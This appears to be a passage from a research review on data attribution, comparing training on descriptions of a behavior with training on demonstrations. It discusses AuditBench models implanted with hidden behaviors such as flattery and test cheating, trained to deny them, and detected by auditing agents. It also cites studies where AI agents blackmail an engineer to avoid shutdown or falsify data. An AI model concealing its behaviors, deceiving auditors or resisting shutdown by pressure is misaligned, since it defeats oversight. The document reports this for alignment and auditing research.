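For the sample conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 3,000 scenarios per behavior, including borderline ones in which the behavior should not appear. It then played the user in a two-turn conversation for each scenario. A version of Claude Sonnet trained only to be helpful played PRISM-4, with instructions to show the behavior. The researchers added 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the model would behave normally the rest of the time.

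| | Document route | Conversation route |
|---|---|---|
| Texts about the behavior | 40,000 documents | 3,000 conversations |
| Other texts | None | 3,000 conversations |
| What the model learns to predict | The document | Only the assistant's messages |
| Training steps | 5,000 | 750 |

The numbers of steps follow from a single pass through the data in batches of eight.

The instructions called for several specific ways in which the behavior had appeared, so many of the documents probably contain narrated examples of PRISM-4 flattering someone or cheating on a test. The documents are therefore not pure descriptions, but they are still much less like demonstrations than the conversations are.

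### Which route left the behavior easier to find

To measure how strongly a model showed a behavior, Sheshadri and colleagues generated 50 scenarios meant to elicit it. A language model scored each response from 0 to 10, and the researchers calculated the share that scored at least 5. All 56 models showed their behavior more often than the untrained Llama model did, so both training methods worked.

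These scores don't measure how well the documents worked alone, because the document-trained models were also trained on demonstrations in a second stage. After the first stage, many models readily confessed to their behavior when asked, so the researchers trained them to stop confessing. They used either ordinary fine-tuning on conversations with the confessions edited out or a method called KTO, which also penalizes the original confessions. Both methods included 1,000 conversations that show the behavior, to keep the models from losing it.

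An attribution study would need the models from before the second stage. These should be recoverable in principle, because that stage trained a separate set of LoRA weights and left the first set unchanged. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the documents were enough to induce the behavior when the prompt identified the model as PRISM-4.

The behavior was easier to detect in the document-trained models, which confessed to it more often, even after the second stage. Sheshadri and colleagues also had an AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, question each model and make ten guesses about its behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. Averaged across all the agent's tools, it succeeded in 51 percent of runs on document-trained models with ordinary fine-tuning in the second stage, and in 22 percent of runs on conversation-trained models with KTO.

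Those two groups differ in both stages, so the route alone doesn't explain the gap. Among models with the same ordinary fine-tuning in the second stage, an agent that could only chat succeeded in 40 percent of runs on document-trained models and about 34 percent on conversation-trained ones. With tools for examining a model's internal activity, the success rate rose to 47 percent on document-trained models and barely changed on conversation-trained ones.

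The most effective tool let the agent use the model to continue plain text, with no chat formatting, from many different openings. With it, the agent succeeded in 87 percent of runs on document-trained models after ordinary fine-tuning and 83 percent after KTO. The tool helped much less with conversation-trained models. This is probably because a document-trained model tends to continue plain text with something like its training documents. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which trains models on the AuditBench documents alone, reprints one of these documents, a letter to a customer who disputed an invoice for PRISM-4's writing services. In a simpler test, Sheshadri and colleagues gave the models just the word "Dear" to continue.

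This suggests that one could find out what kind of text a model learned from, without computing gradients, by sampling plain text and imaginary user messages from it and checking which mention the behavior. But this may not clearly separate the two kinds of training. One behavior is to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. When the agent had the conversation-trained model write user messages, many of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behavior in 14 of 16 runs. The document-trained model also wrote such messages, and the agent identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs. The 1,000 added conversations may explain why the document-trained model did this, but only testing the first-stage models could confirm it.

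The difference in confessions may also come from the content of the training texts. The instructions for the conversations told Claude never to admit to the behavior. The documents also mention that PRISM-4 denies it, but they repeatedly describe the behavior itself.

### The comparison nobody has run

None of AuditBench's 13 tool configurations uses training data attribution. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of influence scores between matched models, one trained on descriptions of a behavior and the other on demonstrations of it.

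The AuditBench pairs are the closest existing material for such a test. Both models in a pair have the same behavior, fictional identity and starting point, and the researchers released the training data. The added training data is the known source of anything the Llama model didn't already do before that training, whereas nobody knew the sources beforehand in the searches for the origins of role-play and mathematical reasoning. An investigator could follow the procedure of Sindlinger and colleagues and use only queries on which the model shows the behavior after the added training but not before.

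A model trained only on documents isn't enough to test whether attribution scores documents higher than conversations. But an influence function can score any text, including text the model never trained on, so the investigator could score both the documents and the conversations on the document-trained model and again on the conversation-trained one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a random document outranks a random conversation 30 percent of the time in the document-trained model and 10 percent of the time in the conversation-trained one. Conversations usually rank higher in both models, perhaps only because they share the query's format. The 20-point difference would still be evidence that the scores depend on what each model was trained on.

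The difference could also go the other way. The 40,000 documents built on about ten facts are very repetitive, so the document-trained model may have nearly memorized their content and give its own sources lower scores than the other model would. Computing the scores with and without the log-odds correction of Yu and colleagues would therefore be worthwhile.

Format is probably the most serious obstacle. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) collects evidence that gradients reflect the surface form of a text more than its content. In one study it cites, the examples selected because their gradients were similar to those of harmful data were lists, bullet points and math questions. An AuditBench document and an AuditBench conversation differ in format as well as in whether they describe or demonstrate the behavior, so either difference could explain a gap between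 their scores.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) converted documents about the character of Anthropic's assistant Claude into chats in which a user asks about Claude's values and the assistant answers with a lightly reworded version of the document. These chats have the format of demonstrations but only describe how Claude behaves. If attribution ranked them as high as real demonstrations, the advantage of demonstrations would come from their format.

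Baines and colleagues instead kept the form constant. For their trading-ship experiments, they printed two company memos about the same tie-breaking rule. One explains in general terms why a crew with more deferrals this quarter goes first. The other works through a case in which four crews have 4, 3, 2 and 1 deferrals, and assigns the run to the first. The instructions for writing the memos differed only in whether they asked for a general treatment or a worked example. Comparing many such pairs would show whether narrated examples receive more weight in attribution than descriptions when both look alike. This would need less compute than a study of AuditBench's 70-billion-parameter models, because Baines and colleagues found effects in models with 12 billion parameters.

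Comparisons also need to control for the amount of text. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to show compassion for animals. The model scored 77 percent on their test after training on documents and 40 percent after training on questions and answers. But the document version learned from 5.12 million tokens and the question-and-answer version from only 0.19 million, because it trained only on the assistant's short answers. They acknowledge that this compares two whole training procedures rather than two kinds of text. The documents' advantage also disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

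*MathaMAGICal* (2026), a study of arithmetic, comes closest to a direct comparison of attributions. It trains models from scratch on web text mixed with four families of synthetic data, each with the same number of tokens and the same amount of repetition. One family consists of procedures in words, and another of single arithmetic facts. The study compares the scores of whole families using MAGIC, which differentiates through the training steps, instead of an influence function.

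The study doesn't compare matched models, since all four families are in one mixture. The procedures in words also go through the same calculation as two of the other families, so they are closer to worked examples than to general rules. But two of the study's methodological findings would matter for AuditBench. Attribution over the full training run failed its validation, so the study scores windows of 100 steps. Rankings of individual blocks of text also did not carry over from one training run to another. If this is also true of larger models, comparing a document-trained model with a conversation-trained one would require totals for each kind of text, averaged over several runs.

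AuditBench also contains a small, accidental attribution problem. Some models trained with KTO would finish a reply and then write the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this to a bug that had put user messages where assistant replies belonged in about 11 percent of the training pairs. Correcting the data and retraining the worst-affected model reduced the share of such replies from 66 to 0.6 percent. An attribution method applied to the faulty model should rank the faulty pairs first. This would be an easy test because the pairs directly demonstrate the behavior, so a method that failed it would be unlikely to work on documents that only describe a behavior.

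### Documents first, conversations second

Developers can usually use both routes. In 2026, several groups studied training on documents first and conversations second. Baines and colleagues credit Chloe Li and colleagues with first showing that this can work. In Li and colleagues' method, called model spec midtraining, the documents discuss a model spec, which sets out how the model should behave. These documents influence what the model learns from later examples that fit more than one motive.

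The trading-ship experiments show how strongly each kind of training data affects the model's choices. Baines and colleagues also reversed their test with 164 conflicting demonstrations. This time, those demonstrations favored the charter, and the rest were consistent with either following the charter or choosing the cheapest crew. The table shows the results with the earlier figures for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Each figure is the share of conflicting choices in which the model followed the charter after training on 50 million tokens of documents.

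| Documents before the demonstrations | All demonstrations ambiguous | 164 favor the charter |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the charter | 22% | 65% |
| General descriptions of the charter | 37% | 80% |
| Descriptions and worked examples | 65% | 88% |

In this setting, 164 clear demonstrations had as much effect as 50 million tokens of descriptions and worked examples. Combining the two worked better than using either alone.

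Documents worked less well in a second setting, where Baines and colleagues invented a programming language called Python 4. Its rules include a third truth value, "Perhaps", and two semicolons at the end of every line. The models were trained on documents describing eight rules, then on programs that used four of them. They became better at those four and worse at the other four. Demonstrating some of the described rules can therefore make a model worse at following the rest.

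The type of later training also mattered. After ordinary fine-tuning on ambiguous choices, another Gemma model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 34 percent more than a control model did. After reinforcement learning on the same task, the difference was 8 percent. When the researchers let the model reason before answering, it sometimes quoted phrases from the charter and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. If an attribution query included that reasoning, the charter documents would probably score high, even though the model's choice went against them. A query that covered only the choice would avoid this.

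Kutasov and colleagues are more optimistic. They tested Claude models in fictional scenarios where an AI agent can serve its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. They believe that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned about AI from pretraining text. Tice and colleagues measured this influence directly. Kutasov and colleagues trained on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

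The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The reinforcement learning in *Teaching Claude Why* rewarded harmless behavior, which the documents also encouraged, while models in the trading-ship experiments could earn just as much reward by ignoring the charter. The effects of documents seem to last when later training supports them. Kutasov and colleagues also had much more control over their models' earlier training than outside researchers have.

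Kutasov and colleagues compared documents with the same content in chat form. Models trained on the documents recalled facts about the constitution better and made up fewer answers, but the two forms differed much less on open-ended questions about values, which are closer to tests of behavior. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas chats might teach the model that the assistant invents answers on the subject.

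### Answers that give their reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* reports an experiment that used only demonstrations. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of scenarios much like the test, in which the assistant always behaved well. This reduced the rate of misaligned behavior only from 22 to 15 percent. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and be open about uncertainty, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant again always behaved well, but it discussed its ethical reasons more often. Training on the best set of these responses reduced the rate to about 3 percent.

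In one of these responses, the assistant considers whether to alter performance data in its own favor. It says this would be falsifying records and decides to object openly instead. The response printed for comparison, from a different scenario, mostly lists the tasks and facts of the case, but it also names an ethical dilemma, so the two responses differ only in degree.

A third dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, resembled the test less. Training on 3 million tokens of it reduced misaligned behavior to about 1 percent, the same level reached with 85 million tokens of the responses that resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behavior can work better than demonstrations alone, and that doing both seems to work best.

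That conclusion is plausible, but the experiments changed more than whether reasons were given. For the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution as closely as possible. Without this step, the rate was 19 percent, close to the original model's 22 percent, even though the prompt for those answers also encouraged following the constitution. The quality of the answers clearly mattered, and not just any explanation was enough.

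Baines and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale. They added phrases to the demonstrations, such as a sign-off stating that the dispatcher had made the assignment under the charter, but none strongly affected how the models generalized. The phrases may have taught the models nothing because they name the charter without explaining why it favors one crew.

Responses that include reasons are hard to sort into descriptions and demonstrations. After training on the advice dataset, one model refused to blackmail an engineer and wrote that an AI willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down should be shut down. A training response like this would be a demonstration, because the assistant acts well in a chat. But the statement about shutdown is also a general claim about how AI systems ought to behave, and it could appear unchanged in an article. A single label or influence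 score for the whole response would not show which part the model learned from.

An investigator can score the reasons and the action separately, as with the rules and cases in the sorting documents, but which appears more influential depends on whether the investigator uses the total, the average or only the highest token scores. Suppose a response has 300 tokens of reasons, each scoring 0.01, and 20 tokens of action, each scoring 0.05. The reasons total 3 and the action 1, so the reasons, which describe the behavior, account for three-quarters of the influence. Per token, however, the action is five times as influential. Keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens, as Yu and colleagues did for their invented functions, would discard the reasons.

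Another difficulty, which Yu and colleagues note when describing the method, is that a token's score doesn't estimate the effect of deleting that token, because the model's activity at each position also reflects the text before it. If the reasons come before the action, some of the action's score may therefore depend on the reasons, and adding up token scores can't separate out that part.

Retraining could test whether the reasons matter as context for the action or as text the model learns to predict. One model would train on the full responses and another on the same responses with the reasons deleted. A third would have the reasons in its context but train only on predicting the action, just as the conversation-trained models in AuditBench have the user's messages in context but aren't trained to predict them. If the third model behaved as well as the first, the reasons would matter mainly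 as context. If it did no better than the second, the first model must have learned from predicting the reasons, and an accurate attribution method should give much of the credit to the tokens in the reasons.

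## Dividing credit when both kinds of document are present

An attribution method could score every document correctly and still misstate how much of a behavior came from descriptions and how much from demonstrations. Each score estimates the effect of one document while all the others are present, and the two kinds of document can stand in for each other. Four models are enough to show the problem, without any gradients. The rates in this table are invented:

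| What the model read about Pangolin | Replies in German |
|---|---|
| Neither kind | 2% |
| Descriptions only | 60% |
| Demonstrations only | 90% |
| Both kinds | 92% |

Removing the descriptions from the full training set causes a drop of 2 percentage points, and removing the demonstrations causes a drop of 32. These add up to 34, but removing both causes a drop of 90. Either kind of document can produce the remaining 56 points, so they are lost only when both are removed.

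### Splitting the overlap

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides a joint gain by averaging what each player adds over every order in which the players could join. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to training data, where a player can be a single example or a whole group. Joining means adding the group to the training set and training a new model, so these orders have nothing to do with the order in which a model reads its documents. Two groups can join in only two orders. Descriptions add 58 points if they join first and 2 if they join second, while demonstrations add 88 or 32:

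share(descriptions) = (58 + 2) / 2 = 30

share(demonstrations) = (88 + 32) / 2 = 60

The shares add up to 90, and each group gets half of the overlap.

| Question | Descriptions | Demonstrations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far does the rate fall if this kind alone is removed? | 2 | 32 | 34 |
| How far does it rise if this kind alone is added? | 58 | 88 | 146 |
| What share of the joint effect does this kind get? | 30 | 60 | 90 |

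A developer who wants to delete only the descriptions should expect the rate to fall by 2 percentage points. If the developer has already decided to delete the demonstrations, the relevant figure is 58 points, because the descriptions alone would keep the behavior at 60 percent. The Shapley shares are useful for dividing responsibility or payment, but they don't predict the effect of any single intervention, because adding or removing one kind of document never changes the rate by that kind's share.

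The case for these shares is also weaker than it appears. Ghorbani and Zou list three conditions for a fair rule: a source that never changes anything gets zero, interchangeable sources get equal values, and values add up when performance measures do. Leave-one-out, the rule behind the removal figures, meets all three, although Ghorbani and Zou write that it fails them. It fails a further condition, that the shares sum to the total effect. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) accordingly describes the Shapley value as the only rule that meets four conditions.

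The shares also depend on how the investigator groups the documents. Suppose the demonstrations come in two batches, either of which would produce the full effect of demonstrations. If each batch counts as a separate player, the descriptions' share falls from 30 to about 21 points, although the training data is the same. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) raises a related objection, that a company could copy someone else's dataset and receive half the credit. It proposes accounting for which data derives from which. If someone had written the demonstrations by converting the descriptions into chats, this approach could give the descriptions the 58 points they achieve alone and the demonstrations only the additional 32.

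### Scores taken at the finished model

An influence function starts from the model trained on both kinds of document, so its scores resemble the removal figures. They also measure log-probability, which makes the undercount larger. If each rate in the example is the probability of one German reply, the drops in log-probability are

- log(0.92/0.90) = 0.02 nats without the descriptions,
- log(0.92/0.60) = 0.43 nats without the demonstrations,
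- log(0.92/0.02) = 3.83 nats without either.

Even if the scores perfectly predicted the effect of removing each kind of document separately, they would add up to only 12 percent of the effect of removing both. They would also make the demonstrations look 19 times as influential as the descriptions, although the descriptions alone could produce the behavior 60 percent of the time.

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) points out the same problem within clusters of similar examples. The 300 paraphrases about Pangolin probably form such a cluster. Yu and colleagues found that recall fell as more documents stated the same fact.

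### When each kind needs the other

Demonstrations can also make descriptions more credible. *Tell, don't show* included realized descriptions for this purpose. The two kinds of document then reinforce each other, as they did in Cook and colleagues' work with Python functions.

In another invented example, the rate is 2 percent with neither kind of document, 6 percent with descriptions only, 30 percent with demonstrations only and 62 percent with both. Removing only the descriptions lowers the rate by 32 points, and removing only the demonstrations lowers it by 56. These drops sum to 88 points, but the joint effect is only 60, so the removal figures count some of it twice. The Shapley shares are 18 points for descriptions and 42 for demonstrations.

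But whether two groups reinforce each other can depend on the unit. In this example, adding descriptions raises the rate from 2 to 6 percent without demonstrations and from 30 to 62 percent with them. The groups reinforce each other in percentage points, because the gain is 4 points without demonstrations and 32 with them. They overlap in log-probability, because descriptions triple the rate without demonstrations but only about double it with them. In log-odds they are nearly independent, with a gain of 1.1 nats without demonstrations and 1.3 with them. An investigator should choose the unit before seeing the results and use it for both the scores and the retraining. Log-odds are probably the best choice, because percentages have little room to move near 0 and 100.

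The trading-ship experiments of Baines and colleagues come close to supplying four real measurements. General descriptions of the charter added 15 points to compliance whether or not the later demonstrations included the 164 that clearly favored the charter, so removal, addition and the Shapley value would all give the descriptions 15 and the clear demonstrations 43. Documents that also contained worked examples added 43 points without the clear demonstrations but only 23 with them. The worked examples may therefore have overlapped with the demonstrations in a way the general descriptions did not. This reading is tentative because most conditions had a single training run, and even the models without clear demonstrations had trained on ambiguous ones.

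### Do summed scores predict the removal of a group?

By convention, a group's influence score is the sum of its members' scores. Koh and colleagues tested this on five datasets, using 1,700 groups per dataset, each containing 0.25 to 25 percent of the training examples. The predicted and actual effects of removing a group had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, although the predictions were usually too small. These results are for logistic regression, which has a single best solution. Koh and colleagues also show that such a correlation need not hold in general.

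It often fails in neural networks. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) built groups of similar examples and retrained without them. Across six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to a small image network, the correlation for summed scores ranged from strong to nearly zero.

Their remedy is to add a term for the curvature of the query's loss, q. Let u(S) be the inverse Hessian times the summed gradients of group S, and let H_q be the matrix of second derivatives of q. Removing S from N documents then changes q by approximately

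(1/N) · ∇qᵀu(S) + (1/2N²) · u(S)ᵀ H_q u(S).

The left-hand term is the ordinary sum of scores. The right-hand term grows with the square of the group's combined effect on the parameters. Suppose removing one paraphrase raises the loss by 0.10 through the left-hand term and 0.02 through the right-hand term. Removing two identical paraphrases doubles the first amount to 0.20 but quadruples the second to 0.08. The total is 0.28, more than twice the 0.12 for a single paraphrase. Adding the right-hand term improved the correlation in all six cases, by as much as 0.67.

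For descriptions S and demonstrations T, the same formula gives the difference between removing both groups together and adding up their separate removals:

(1/N²) · u(S)ᵀ H_q u(T).

The value is positive when the groups overlap and negative when they reinforce each other. An investigator could compute it without retraining, but nobody appears to have done so for descriptions and demonstrations. It describes only models close to the finished one, so it might miss most of a fall from 92 to 2 percent.

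*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) proposed a different correction, which accounts for how the parameters respond when data is removed. On a small logistic regression, it helped most when more than a third of the data was removed. Heo and colleagues found it unstable in the neural-network tests.

They did not check group removal on a language model, but they used the scores to choose 5 percent of about 270,000 instruction examples for training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training on the examples with the highest ordinary scores gave an average of 57.3 across seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for a random choice. Penalizing overlap raised the average to 66.9. Highly ranked documents can evidently duplicate each other so much that they make a poor training set, though this experiment doesn't measure how well the scores predict the effect of removing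 a group.

Some of the error in ordinary scores comes from approximating the influence function, and some from using a slope to predict a large change. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) separated the two by computing the slope exactly. When they removed a random 1 percent of the data, their predictions correlated with the actual losses at 0.96 for an image model and 0.97 for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, while EK-FAC and TRAK mostly stayed below 0.4. The exact method became less accurate when 20 percent of the data was removed.

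Random removal is an easy test here because it leaves about 99 percent of the paraphrases in place. Deleting every description of Pangolin might remove less data yet change the model's behavior much more. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) proves that the average effect of deleting a group equals the sum of its members' influences plus a residual. Those influences are averages over random training subsets, so they are more like Shapley values than like scores from one finished model.

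### The same data, a different model

Retraining results also vary from run to run. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this by fixing the starting parameters and data order, so that only the training data can change the model. An investigator can then learn what the documents did in one particular run, but a developer who plans to train a new model needs the average over many runs.

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, trained 2,550 small GPT-2 models to test how well scores predict the effect of removing a single example. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained one model on 1,024 text passages and 50 more models, each with one of those passages left out. After averaging over the seeds, the correlation between scores and actual effects was 0.36 for an existing method and 0.40 for their own. The agreement was only moderate even with this much averaging, though some noise surely remained.

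An average can also hide differences between training runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a small regression example in which removing one data point shifts the average prediction most, while removing a different point makes the predictions vary far more between runs. A rate of 60 percent from descriptions could mean that every model answers in German 60 percent of the time, or that six models in ten always do and the rest never do. Descriptions would need different treatment in the two cases, and telling the cases apart requires looking at the individual runs.

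### An experiment with four conditions

The invented table is also a design for a real experiment. Sindlinger and colleagues needed only two conditions, with and without the data for a property, because they chose properties that plausibly depend on specific examples rather than on interactions between them. Here the interaction is what needs measuring, so the experiment needs four:

| Condition | Articles | Chats |
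|---|---|---|
| Neither | About an unrelated chatbot | Ordinary |
| Descriptions | About Pangolin | Ordinary |
| Demonstrations | About an unrelated chatbot | Pangolin answering in German |
| Both | About Pangolin | Pangolin answering in German |

The unrelated articles and ordinary chats keep the amount of text the same. Li and colleagues warn that deleting data while keeping the number of passes fixed also reduces the number of training steps, which alone may change the model. The articles and chats should contain equal numbers of tokens that the model is trained to predict, leaving out users' messages if the training does. They should also have similar numbers of paraphrases and repetitions.

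The number of seeds depends on how large an interaction the investigator hopes to detect. In log-odds, the interaction is

both − descriptions − demonstrations + neither.

If each condition varied between runs by 0.77 nats, as the effects in the medical-advice task did, ten seeds per condition would give a 95 percent interval of roughly ±1 nat. That would easily be enough to detect the overlap of about 4 nats in the opening example, but not the reinforcement of 0.2 nats in the later one. Using the same starting parameters and, as far as possible, the same data order across the four conditions should reduce the noise. Ten seeds would require 40 fine-tuning runs, which is practical with a small model.

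The queries should use both the chat format of the demonstrations and a format found in neither the articles nor the chats, which could be an email to Pangolin with its reply underneath. Both test the behavior itself, so neither favors the descriptions by restating them. For each prompt, the measured quantity f could be the log-probability of a German reply minus that of an English reply with the same meaning. If demonstrations outscore descriptions by much more on the chat queries than on the email queries, and retraining shows no such difference, the shared chat format is inflating the demonstrations' scores.

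The investigator would then add up the scores in the model trained on both kinds and compare them with retraining. Because the Demonstrations condition replaces the Pangolin articles with unrelated ones, the prediction has to include both sets:

f(Both) − f(Demonstrations) ≈ (1/N) · [Σ score(Pangolin articles) − Σ score(unrelated articles)].

The chats have a matching formula. Exact influence would be a useful check, but each query takes three to five times as much compute as a training run. Averaging f over all the prompts in one format reduces the total compute by turning them into a single query. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) presents a method intended to reduce the compute when an investigator needs separate results for many prompts.

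Scoring the Pangolin articles again in the model trained only on descriptions would directly test for the undercount. In the opening example, removing the articles lowers the log-probability of the German reply by 0.02 nats when demonstrations are present and by 3.4 nats when demonstrations are absent. Influence scores may not differ by that much, but if the articles' total score is nearly the same in both models, the method has failed to detect the overlap.
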